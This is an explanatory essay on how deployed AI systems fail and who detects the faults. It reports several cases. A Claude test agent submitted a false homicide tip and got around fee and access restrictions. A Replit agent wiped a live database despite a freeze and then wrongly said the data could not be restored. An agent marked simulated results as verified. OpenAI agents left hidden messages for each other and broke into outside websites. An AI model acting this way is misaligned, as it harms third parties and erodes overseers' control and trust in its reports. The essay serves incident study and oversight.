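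OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction instead. That is probably a better proxy, since people may tire of flattery, but someone could be satisfied for years with an assistant that never contradicts them. In a later account, OpenAI said it would also add tests for sycophancy and block a release over bad behaviour even if the A/B results looked good. It's unclear whether it will really hold back a popular model because a few testers have a bad feeling about it, since those testers will sometimes be wrong.

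### Gaps in instructions: the Philadelphia tip

Even a well-trained model needs instructions for a particular job, and these can leave something out too. In July 2026, during one of Anthropic's own automated tests, a Claude model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The website it used and the police were real.

The model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was assigned to invent example tasks on randomly selected webpages and carry them out. According to Anthropic's account, quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), the instructions prohibited Claude from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything "destructive". They did not prohibit submitting forms.

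On 18 July, at 11:27 p.m., Claude reached a page about an unsolved homicide that included a form for tips. It wrote that it might have information and that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), citing Anthropic's report, notes that the website contained no description. Claude left the name and contact fields empty and submitted the form.

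Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days later. The police say the company told them on 7 October and met them the next day, while a note in Anthropic's report dates the disclosure to 8 October. Anthropic published the report on 9 October. The police found the tip marked as spam in the website's records, and no investigator had received it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) quotes the department calling the delay "unacceptable". It also reports that Anthropic shut down the test process and added a validation step for future tests.

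Claude seems to have broken none of the explicit prohibitions. It didn't log in, buy anything or enter personal data. Whether a false tip is "destructive" is debatable, since it deletes nothing but could waste detectives' time or throw suspicion on an innocent person. Anthropic interprets the tip as example content, not an attempt to mislead anyone. That seems plausible, since an invented tip is a reasonable way to show how to fill in a tip form, but it became a problem when Claude submitted it.

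Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists submitting sensitive forms as one of four categories of unintended behaviour. In the others, Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, worked around restrictions to reach data behind a fee or access token, and used link-shortening services to get around a tool's limits. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributes most of these cases to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around an obstacle when it should stop. This explanation fits the data behind a fee but doesn't fit the tip very well, because nothing had blocked Claude's task. The remedies also differ, since a persistent agent needs to learn when to give up, while Claude needed to know that the example it entered on the police website would reach real people.

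The retailer's policy has a similar gap. It caps refunds but doesn't mention vouchers, so an agent trying to satisfy a shopper could offer her a $500 voucher. A blanket ban on submitting forms can be too broad, since a search box is technically a form. The alternative is to list what the agent may do and forbid the rest. Anthropic could have let Claude submit forms only on practice websites, which would have prevented the tip but made the test less realistic.

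### Findings that nobody asked for

A narrow task can also make a system leave out something important. Suppose a hospital asks a model to assess a lump in a patient's lung, and the same scan shows a collapsed lung that could kill the patient within hours. A good radiologist would mention the collapsed lung. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (Shin, 2026) tested whether AI models would too.

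Shin wrote 64 text-based radiology scenarios, each with a lung nodule and an unrelated danger, such as air under the diaphragm or a widened aorta. Four models received each scenario with each of three instructions. The open instruction was to report all clinically significant findings, the focused one was to give a detailed work-up of the nodule, and the strict one was to report only the nodule and mention nothing else. Two other language models judged whether each response included the danger, and their judgments agreed almost perfectly.

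| Model | Open | Focused | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 100% | 8% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | about 100% | 9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | about 100% | 48% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | about 100% | 53% | 0% |

The percentages are the share of scenarios in which the model reported the danger. To separate omission from inability, Shin counted only scenarios in which the model had reported the danger under the open instruction, so the models could identify what they omitted. For each of these scenarios, the gap is 1 if the model left the danger out under the narrower instruction and 0 if it didn't.

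The strict results are the least worrying, despite the zeros, because the models followed the instruction exactly. The focused instruction is more realistic and didn't forbid anything. A doctor who asks for a detailed work-up of a nodule isn't asking the model to leave out a collapsed lung, yet the two GPT models left it out more than nine times out of ten.

Shin found a similar effect with images. The models had to count pairs of ribs on chest images onto which Shin had pasted a yellow star or a faint disc. Neither GPT model ever mentioned the star, and the two Claude models mentioned it about half the time. When asked to describe everything they saw, the four models reported it in 79% to 96% of cases. This part of the study used only 12 original images, including two duplicates and two that weren't X-rays. Leaving these out did not change the direction of the results.

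People, too, can miss problems outside the task they were given. In an earlier study that Shin cites, eleven of twelve ophthalmologists missed signs of iron poisoning in the eye after being asked to rule out a melanoma.

The effect ranged from minimal to complete across seven models, and one leading model reliably reported the dangers despite its narrow task. Larger models weren't consistently better. The effect was weaker in 36 driving scenarios, where the hazards were more conspicuous. The medical scenarios came from templates rather than real patients, so the percentages don't predict how often a hospital's own system would omit something. A hospital can find out by running the same cases with a narrow and an open instruction and comparing the answers.

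The retailer could also use the open instruction for everything, but Shin points out that exhaustive analysis of every case is costly, which is why organisations give their systems narrow tasks. A second model can do the open-ended part. In a trial with 24 scenarios, a separate critic with an open-ended instruction restored every finding the first model had omitted. The retailer could have another model read each finished conversation and list anything the shopper, the retailer or a third party might object to. This model might well flag the neighbour's phone number, but it would have to read 100,000 conversations a day.

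## How do complexity and high automation turn small faults into large ones?

A second model that reads every finished conversation might catch the neighbour's phone number, but it would add another part that can go wrong. The retailer's product already combines a model, written instructions, a payment program and a connection to the courier's records, and several companies maintain them. A small fault in one part can cause trouble in another. Since the agent works fast and mostly without staff, it can then repeat the mistake thousands of times before anyone notices.

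### Parts that depend on each other

*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley and colleagues at Google, 2015) summed up this problem as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". In conventional software, engineers can often replace one part without touching the rest, provided the new part accepts the same inputs and returns the same kind of output. But a trained model mixes its inputs, so changing one alters how much the others count. Improving one model can even make a whole system less accurate, if its remaining errors coincide more often with those of the other models.

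A developer's update can break a customer's product in this way. Suppose the retailer's payment program pays a refund whenever the agent's internal note contains the word "approved". The old model always wrote either "approved" or "refer to staff". The developer then releases a better model, which writes fuller notes, such as "not yet approved, refer to staff". The program finds the word "approved" and pays the refund, even though the agent correctly referred the case to staff. The developer's tests show an improvement, and the retailer has changed nothing.

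Even a developer that controls both the model and the product can miss the harm from a small change. In April 2026 Anthropic was preparing its coding agent, Claude Code, for a new model that tended to write at length. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that the company added an instruction limiting the agent to 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, 100 words in its final answer. Several weeks of internal testing showed no harm. After users complained about quality, engineers removed the instructions line by line and ran a wider set of tests. One test showed that the word limits caused a 3% drop for both the old and new models, and Anthropic withdrew the limits four days after release.

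A retailer that rents a model has less information, because it can't inspect the model and may not learn exactly what has changed. For *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 people who build software on other organisations' models and surveyed 86. Most knew about the risks but often took inadequate precautions when preparing a project and choosing a model.

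### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that combine interactive complexity with tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that parts can affect each other in ways that nobody planned and that operators can't readily see or understand. Tight coupling means that each step follows quickly from the last, leaving little time to stop and think. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they result from the system's design, however careful its operators are.

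His main example was the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A lamp on the control panel went out, which suggested that the valve had closed, but the lamp only showed whether the valve had received the signal to close. The operators thought the reactor had too much water and cut the emergency supply, and part of the core melted.

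Another sociologist, Andrew Hopkins, objected in 2001 that Three Mile Island doesn't fit the theory. A valve had stuck open at a similar plant in Ohio in 1977, and the operators there had at first made the same mistake. An engineer at the manufacturer warned that it could happen again, but the warning never reached Three Mile Island. If Hopkins is right, better management could have prevented the accident.

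The two explanations lead to different remedies. Perrow's suggests loosening the coupling, for instance by holding each refund for an hour before the money leaves the account, though he also warned that safety devices add complexity. Hopkins's objection suggests that the retailer should take early complaints seriously and pass them to someone who can act on them. The retailer can do both, but the delay helps only if someone checks the refunds during that hour.

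### Three overlapping faults at Anthropic

In August and early September 2025, some users of Anthropic's Claude models got noticeably worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces this to three faults in the software and servers that run the models.

| Fault | Introduced | Effect | Published extent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August | Worse answers from Sonnet 4 | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour |
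| Wrong server settings | 25 August | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, obvious errors in code | None |
| Error in choosing the next word | 25–26 August | Worse answers from Haiku 3.5 and possibly two other models | None |

The first fault sent ordinary requests to servers that Anthropic had configured for very long texts. It stayed small for more than three weeks. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how they spread work across servers, which accidentally sent many more ordinary requests to the wrong ones. Two days later, the share of requests sent to the wrong servers peaked at 16%. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misdirected. The system also tended to send a user's follow-up requests to the same server, so some people got repeated bad answers while others saw nothing unusual.

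The third fault is close to what Perrow described. A language model gives each possible next word, or part of a word, a probability, and a separate program then picks one. In December 2024 Anthropic found that this program sometimes dropped the most probable word, and engineers wrote a workaround. In August 2025 they corrected what they believed was the cause and removed the workaround, which had also been hiding a deeper bug in a shortcut for finding the most probable words quickly. The shortcut sometimes returned completely wrong results. Whether it did so depended on how many requests the servers handled together and even on whether engineers had switched on their debugging tools, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

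Anthropic's evaluations didn't capture the problems users were reporting. According to Anthropic, the evaluations were too noisy, and Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. A rough calculation shows how noise can hide such a fault. Suppose a model gets 80% of 1,000 test questions right on the correct servers and 70% on the wrong ones. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong servers, the expected score falls by 0.08 percentage points, and if 16% do, it falls by 1.6 points. Chance alone gives such a score a standard deviation of about 1.3 points, so even at its worst, the fault would be hard to distinguish from chance in a single test.

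Users had begun to complain in early August, but their complaints were hard to tell from the usual ones. Each fault produced different symptoms on different platforms, so together they looked like random decline. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's routine change. Hopkins's objection has some force here, since the warnings existed, but someone would have had to pick them out from the other complaints, and they had three different causes.

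### Fifty steps

An agent that takes many steps can also fail because of its own earlier mistakes. Suppose a task has 50 steps and the agent gets each one right 99% of the time. If errors are independent and never repaired, the whole task succeeds with probability 0.99^50, or about 61%. At 99.9% per step, the probability rises to about 95%. If the agent is still right 99% of the time but notices and fixes half of its errors, its effective success rate per step is 99.5%, and the task succeeds about 78% of the time.

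Both assumptions are doubtful. Agents correct some of their errors, so the true figure may be higher than 61%. But a wrong belief at step 5 can also make the next 20 steps wrong, which the formula doesn't account for.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in a simulated software company where an agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find some code. The agent, which was logged into the company chat as an administrator, renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question to a different colleague and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for an answer.

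The study, from November 2026, traced the errors in 95 failed test runs of six systems in which several agents work together. The tasks involved answering questions and writing programs in isolated environments. In the largest group of runs, the error that caused the failure occurred a median of 18% of the way through, and the failure became visible a median of 67% of the run later. In a 50-step task, that would mean an error at about step 9 and another 33 or 34 steps before anything looked wrong.

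In 68 of the 95 runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed. Agents acted on it in only seven of these. In 41 runs an agent received the evidence but never mentioned it, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One agent whose job was to check results noted that some distances to gyms were "simulated", but still reported the gyms as verified.

Noticing a problem didn't help much. An agent or a checking tool flagged one in 29 runs, and agents tried a remedy in 34, usually a new plan or another attempt, but no remedy fully removed the error. The new plan typically changed the next action but kept the false belief behind it, so the agent started looping again. Returning the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough in 35 runs. In another 56, the agent would have repeated the error because the fault lay in the plan, the task description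 or the rule for when to stop.

These figures don't show how often agents recover, because the study looked only at failed runs, though it did find some successful repairs. In 11 runs, people who had previously labelled the same records blamed an earlier step than the one the study identified, and in most of these the agents had corrected that mistake before a different one made the run fail. An AI model, Claude, did the study's labelling, and Wang and colleagues had no second set of human labels to measure its reliability. Claude's choice was within one step of the previous human label in 59% of the runs where they could compare the two.

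The study also found a failure that no agent caused. In 26 of 58 runs in one part of the collection, the model provider's content filter blocked a request from the coordinating agent, which stopped the run. In 25 of these, the surrounding software then printed a "final answer" that no agent had written. The people who labelled the runs blamed an agent other than the coordinator in 21 of the 25, most often the web-browsing agent. The filter and the software each did roughly what their programmers intended, but nobody had planned for the combination.

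### Speed and repetition

The refund agent pays 5,000 refunds a day, or about 200 an hour. If it starts misreading delivery records at 11 p.m. and an employee checks the log at 9 a.m., it will have paid about 2,000 refunds by then. A clerk with the same misunderstanding might have processed 50 in a working day, and a colleague at the next desk might have noticed the mistake.

Automation also concentrates errors. Suppose 100 clerks handle 50 refunds each a day, and each clerk has a 1% chance on any day of misunderstanding a rule and getting all 50 wrong. On average, one clerk does so each day, which makes 50 wrong refunds. If a single agent handles all 5,000 with the same 1% chance, the average is still 50 a day, but the agent makes no such errors on 99 days out of 100 and gets all 5,000 wrong on the other. An agent half as likely to misunderstand the rule would halve the average, but it would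 still occasionally get all 5,000 wrong in a day. At $40 each, those refunds would total $200,000.

The same thing can happen on the road, because every car in a robotaxi fleet runs much the same software. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that three Waymo cars entered the same closed construction zone on Highway 101. Human drivers might have done that too, but California's Department of Motor Vehicles said that Waymo's cars had repeatedly driven into such zones despite corrective measures. The department barred them from the state's freeways starting on 11 November 2026. Waymo said that nobody was hurt and that the cars hit nothing.

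### Michigan's fraud system

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency introduced MiDAS, a software system that relied largely on fixed rules. It compared people's benefit claims with wage reports from employers and decided by itself whether the claimants had committed fraud.

Employers reported wages by the quarter, but people claimed benefits by the week. MiDAS sometimes converted quarterly wages to weekly ones by spreading them evenly over all 13 weeks. If a woman earned $5,200 in the first four weeks of a quarter, then lost her job and truthfully reported no income after that, this method would assign her $400 a week for the whole quarter. She would appear to have hidden $400 in each of the nine weeks she was out of work.

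The software then sent her a questionnaire. These questionnaires often went to online accounts that people had stopped checking once they no longer claimed benefits, and anyone who didn't answer within ten days could automatically receive a finding of fraud. The state demanded repayment of the benefits, a penalty of four times that amount, and interest. A person who had received $1,000 could owe more than $5,000.

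In 2017 the agency completed its own review of 40,195 fraud findings that the software had made alone between October 2013 and August 2015, and concluded that 85% of them, about 34,000, were wrong. A clerk who made the same mistake would probably have heard from angry claimants within weeks. But the state had also cut hundreds of jobs at the agency, so fewer people were left to answer the phone or notice a pattern. Those who remain after such cuts may also lose the skill to do the work.

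In the same review, 44% of another 22,589 findings were wrong even though an employee had played some part in them. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, so the gap between 85% and 44% doesn't measure what the employees contributed.

### A deleted database

Sometimes a single action is enough to turn a small fault into a large one. In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. He had told the agent to change nothing without his permission, but it ran a command that wiped the application's live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies. The agent then reported that the data couldn't be restored, but Lemkin tried anyway and recovered it.

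According to Lemkin's public posts, the agent's explanation was that it had "panicked" and that the database had looked empty. This is not strong evidence, because a model can produce a plausible account of its actions without reliable access to their cause. The way the agent was set up explains more of the damage. Lemkin had stated the freeze only in a chat, so no software enforced it, and the agent could change the live database from the same place where it tried out new code. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would automatically separate test databases from live ones. This separation loosens the coupling, in Perrow's sense, because an agent can then wipe the test copy without harming the customer.

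Human engineers delete live data too. In 2017 a tired engineer at the software company GitLab ran a deletion command on the wrong server, and the company permanently lost about six hours of data. Separating the two databases protects against mistakes by both people and AI systems.

### The San Francisco power cut

Some developers try to limit the damage by having the system ask a person when it is unsure. This precaution became the bottleneck on 20 December 2025, when a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco.

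Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and they handled more than 7,000 dark signals this way that day. Sometimes, though, a car requests confirmation from a remote assistant and waits for the reply before going. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks out of caution in its early days, and that they had worked during smaller power cuts.

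Waymo's filing to the state's regulator (2026) gives the fullest account. Some traffic lights were out by noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m. their requests for confirmation rose far above the usual level. Replies slowed, and some cars stood waiting at dark junctions. Waymo suspended its service at about 5.55 p.m.

Such delays can appear suddenly. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the assistants can answer ten requests a minute. If nine arrive each minute, most cars wait only briefly. If requests rise by a third, to twelve a minute, the queue grows by two cars a minute. After 55 minutes, 110 cars are waiting, and the last will wait 11 minutes for its turn.

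Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which a car couldn't proceed without outside help. The car drove on by itself after more than 96% of these stops, and people had to retrieve it after the rest. Not all the stops were related to dark signals, since the regulator's measure also includes stops in ordinary traffic jams. *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, by the county's transport authority (SFCTA), puts the number of stalled robotaxis at over 1,500, apparently counting stops as cars.

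SFCTA reports that stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers trying to clear the roads called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times, and that one of them spent 53 minutes on hold. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that the company had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars across the country.

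Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. That seems right. Waiting for confirmation at a dark junction is sensible for a single car, but the plan depended on few cars asking at the same time, and a power cut makes many ask at once. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS) pointed out that some robotaxis were blocking others. Assistants who deal with each car separately may struggle to clear such a jam, because the cars have to move in the right order.

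Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about broken traffic lights, which should help staff react sooner. It can also now mark an area as blacked out so that its cars send fewer requests. This shortens the queue but removes some human checks, so Waymo has to rely more on its cars' own decisions at the junctions where it previously wanted a person to check them.

### The errors that automation removes

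Stories about failures leave out the accidents that automation prevents. Software doesn't drive drunk or fall asleep, and robotaxis have driven far enough for researchers to compare their safety with that of human drivers.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile, counting only crashes that people would normally report to the police. Collision Repair Mag gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. The injury crash rate was 81% lower. These figures are based on only 64 Waymo crashes from 2021 to 2024, and the results varied between cities. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates*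 (2026) reports that Waymo's advantage ranged from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 35% fewer in San Francisco, but that it did slightly worse than people in Austin, where the sample was small.

Waymo's own data cover much more driving, with 271 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance, or about 3 instead of 58. The company has an interest in the result, but it uses legally required crash reports and publishes the data so that others can check them. Its finding also points the same way as the institute's.

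Automation also changes the mix of crashes. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) notes that a crash type makes up a smaller share of the remaining crashes if its rate falls by more than the total rate. In Waymo's data, injury crashes between vehicles at junctions fell by 96%, but rear-end injury crashes fell by only 48%. Rear-end crashes now make up about half of the injury crashes involving Waymo's cars, compared with about a sixth for human drivers. The count includes crashes that were the other driver's fault.

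I find the crash figures a strong argument for automated driving, and nothing that happened during the power cut refutes them. But they count only crashes, so they leave out a car that waits at a junction and holds up an ambulance. A low average is also weak evidence of how many cars could fail together. Waymo's comparison can't settle the dispute over California's freeways either, because its figures for human drivers exclude freeways.

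## Who notices the problem first?

Crash statistics also leave out cars that drive past a stopped school bus without hitting anyone. Waymo's cars did this repeatedly, and much of the public evidence comes from school districts, not from Waymo. Users likewise complained about GPT-4o's flattery after OpenAI's release tests had missed it. Anthropic, however, discovered the false tip to the Philadelphia police itself. The public seldom hears about faults that a company finds and fixes quietly, so the known cases are weak evidence that outsiders usually find problems before developers do.

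### School buses in Austin

Drivers have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, because children may be crossing the road. The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations by Waymo cars. In one, the car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters report, also mentions that Atlanta's public schools recorded six violations.

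The US vehicle safety regulator, NHTSA, began investigating Waymo in October 2025 after a video from Atlanta showed one of its cars going around a stopped bus, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Waymo changed its software and told NHTSA that all affected cars had the new version by 17 November 2025. On 10 December it filed a recall, a formal notice of a safety defect, for more than 3,000 cars. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* notes that the filing reported no collisions.

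The fix doesn't seem to have been enough. On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo cars because most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025. The agency is examining whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents, and has not yet reached a finding. Waymo says it has had no citations since March.

It is hard to tell from either side's evidence how often the cars still fail. NHTSA's total is not public, and the period after the fix was long, so "most" could be true even if the cars fail less often than before. A lack of citations is also weak evidence, because a car gets one only if somebody catches it.

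The districts were better placed to notice this fault than a company that mainly counts crashes. Their staff know when and where the buses stop, and they have a strong reason to care about each car that passes a stopped bus. Waymo's cars also have cameras, but recordings are useful only if someone knows which fault to look for, and a car that passes a bus without hitting anything doesn't generate a crash report.

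### A count of 480 incidents

In *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026) counted how often outsiders discovered a problem. They started with 1,365 records from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI, and kept the 1,123 from 2020 to 2026 that concerned oversight after release. They then removed malicious misuse and pure misinformation, which left 568 records, and scams, impersonation, copyright disputes and other marginal cases, which left 480.

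Internal monitoring detected 24 of the 480 incidents, or 5%. The other 456 became known through journalists, users, researchers, regulators or court cases.

These figures don't quite test the claim about customers and developers, because the study distinguishes between people inside and outside the organisation that deployed the system. If a hospital's monitoring reveals a fault in software it has bought, the incident counts as internal, even though the customer noticed it before the developer. The external group also includes journalists and regulators, who are often neither customers nor bystanders and may have heard about the problem from someone else.

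The study also reports that organisations complied at least partly with the AI Act's monitoring requirement in 87.5% of the incidents they detected themselves, but in only 5.3% of those detected by outsiders. This comparison is partly circular. Mumtaz and colleagues used software to search the reports for keywords about monitoring, but they also counted how an incident came to light as evidence of monitoring, so an organisation that detected its own fault was more likely to be rated compliant. They have yet to check the automatic coding against experts' judgements.

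### What reaches a public database

A more serious problem is that the database contains only incidents that became public. If the retailer's staff notice on Tuesday morning that the refund agent has misread 40 delivery records, and they correct the payments and change the instructions by lunch, they have no reason to tell a journalist. But the same fault may well end up in the database if a shopper notices it first and posts her conversation online.

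The study has 456 externally discovered incidents and 24 internally discovered ones, a ratio of 19 to 1. If externally discovered faults are also 19 times as likely to become public, organisations find half of all faults themselves. For example, if one in ten external discoveries and one in 190 internal discoveries reach the database, each group represents 4,560 faults. Nobody knows the real difference in reporting rates, so the figure of 95% can't be used to estimate who usually notices first. Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge that the database probably underrepresents faults that companies resolve internally.

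Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, describe six filters that a harm must pass through before it is entered in a public database. The table applies them to the case in which the refund agent gave a shopper the neighbour's mobile number.

| Filter | What has to happen | How the neighbour's case could drop out |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The harm occurs and someone can detect it | The shopper keeps the number and hasn't called yet |
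| Attribution | Someone recognises it as an AI failure | The neighbour assumes that the courier gave out her number |
| Recording | Someone makes a record, and it survives | She complains to a friend but writes nothing down |
| Disclosure and reporting | The record reaches someone who reports it | The retailer logs her call and keeps the log private |
| Capture | The database picks up the report | A local newspaper prints the story, but nobody submits it |
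| Scope | The report fits the database's definition | The editors don't consider one unwanted call a harm |

Losses at the six filters compound. If half of cases pass each filter, only one in 64 reaches the database, and if 80% pass each filter, about a quarter reach it. Companies should be good at getting cases through the first three filters, since they have the logs and know which of their systems use AI. Most of their discoveries probably stop at the fourth, because publishing a fault can cost them sales.

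The filters also favour some external discoveries over others. Mengesha and colleagues expect a database to include a US chatbot's shocking answer that goes viral, or a fatal driverless car crash that a regulator investigates. They think it is unlikely to include a credit-scoring model that disadvantages people from certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English. Perhaps no single applicant can afford to sue, and the lender may eventually replace the model before anyone has identified the pattern.

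### Three incidents at OpenAI

Investigations into OpenAI's agents in 2026 produced unusually detailed timelines, which make it possible to check who noticed what. In each of the three cases below, agents intruded on another organisation's systems or website during OpenAI's own tests or training, not in a customer's deployment.

In July, agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The dates come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Earlier, agents had filled DSEWiki, a disused German wiki for software developers, with messages to one another. Simon Willison, a software developer and blogger, compiled a timeline of that case. The third incident involved a website for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance.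 Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from emails and text messages released to the Australian parliament.

| Incident and stage | Date in 2026 | Who | What they noticed or did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (training) | Late May | A team at OpenAI | Saw agents leaving messages for one another and using the internet without permission |
| Hugging Face (training and tests) | 5 July | OpenAI's security team | Opened an incident after heavy agent activity caused an outage, but didn't grasp its wider significance |
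| Hugging Face (test) | 16 July | Hugging Face | Announced that it had detected and stopped a break-in |
| Hugging Face (test) | 17 July | OpenAI | Contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data |
| Hugging Face (test) | 19 July | OpenAI's security team | Received an alert about unusual activity and began to investigate |
| Hugging Face (test) | 20–21 July | OpenAI | Traced the break-in to its own agents and announced this the next day |
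| Public wiki (test) | 2 June | A moderator of the wiki | Noticed and removed posts that had begun on 24 May |
| Public wiki (test) | Some weeks before September | OpenAI officials | Learned of the case but didn't publish it |
| Public wiki (test) | 4 September | Outside researchers | Published a report on the case |
| Public wiki (test) | 5 September | OpenAI | Acknowledged the case |
| Medicare website (test or training) | By 12 August | OpenAI's security team | Documented the break-in of 19 June while reviewing old records |
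| Medicare website (test or training) | 10 September | OpenAI | Emailed the responsible agency, Services Australia |
| Medicare website (test or training) | 11 September | Services Australia | Found the email |
| Medicare website (test or training) | 15 September | Services Australia | Confirmed the security weakness |

Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with the investigation, who said OpenAI noticed only well after Hugging Face had contained the threat and the FBI had been alerted. But one of OpenAI's teams had seen warning signs in late May, more than six weeks before the break-in. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the outage in July did not know how significant the agents' messages were. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1604* also includes a New York Times report that two employees had warned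 top executives about security months earlier and that the executives ignored them. People inside a company can therefore notice a problem early without the company acting on it.

This case would also be hard to classify in a study like that of Mumtaz and colleagues. OpenAI (2026) wrote in its first statement that its security team had discovered the unusual activity internally, but also acknowledged that Hugging Face had already detected and stopped the activity on its own systems. A keyword search could find support for crediting either company with the discovery.

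In the wiki case, the moderator noticed the posts after nine days and removed them as spam. Outside researchers were the first to connect them publicly with OpenAI, three months later. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that a group led by the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts and rebuilt the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history.

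Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*, which cites Reuters, reports that OpenAI officials had learned of the case weeks earlier and kept it quiet while executives dealt with the Hugging Face break-in. According to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*, OpenAI had treated the break-in as a conventional security incident because it affected the security of OpenAI and others. It classed the wiki case as misaligned behaviour, for which it had no comparable disclosure practice. The case might never have become public without the researchers. Because they published it, a database would probably record it as an external discovery, even though OpenAI already knew about it. Within days, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had reached 12 more websites, and outsiders again revealed the scale of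 the problem.

In the Medicare case, by contrast, Services Australia learned of the break-in from OpenAI, 83 days after it happened. OpenAI took 54 days to find and document the break-in and another 29 to email the agency. It told the agency it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records or personal information. Coker (2026) reported in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* on 24 September that the Australian government had made the case public.

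### What outsiders can see

Outsiders have an advantage when a fault affects something they know well. DSEWiki had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years, so its moderator was unlikely to miss a sudden series of new pages. In mid-June, OpenAI's agents made about 13,000 edits in a week. That was a tiny part of the activity of all the company's agents, and OpenAI later had to search billions of test and training runs for such incidents.

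People who use a system see results that the developer's chosen measures can miss. If the delivery record shows that a parcel arrived, the refund agent's refusal looks correct to the retailer, and only the shopper knows that she doesn't have it. The school districts had the same advantage over Waymo. A developer can add a measure for parcels or buses, but first it has to learn that it needs one.

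There are also far more outsiders than reviewers. Suppose a fault affects 100 of the agent's 100,000 daily conversations, and the retailer's staff read 200 conversations at random each day. They will see the fault about once every five days. If 2% of the affected shoppers complain, the retailer gets two complaints a day. Those complaints should reveal the fault much sooner, unless staff miss them among 500 others about late parcels and damaged goods.

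### What outsiders miss

There will be two complaints a day only if the affected people know something is wrong. Shoppers who receive refunds they aren't entitled to may not realize it, and those who do will probably keep quiet. A website's owner can miss an intrusion entirely if the site keeps working normally, as the Medicare case shows. Other people notice the harm but not its cause. The wiki's moderator, for example, had no obvious way to tell that the spam came from a laboratory's test.

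Harm spread thinly across many people is even harder to see from outside. Suppose the agent grants 70% of refund requests from one part of a city and 60% of otherwise similar requests from another. A shopper whose request fails can't tell whether her address made a difference, because many requests from the favoured area fail too. The retailer could detect the pattern by comparing 1,000 requests from each area, since a difference of ten percentage points is more than four times the standard deviation expected from chance, which is about two points. But it will only do so if somebody thinks to compare requests by address.

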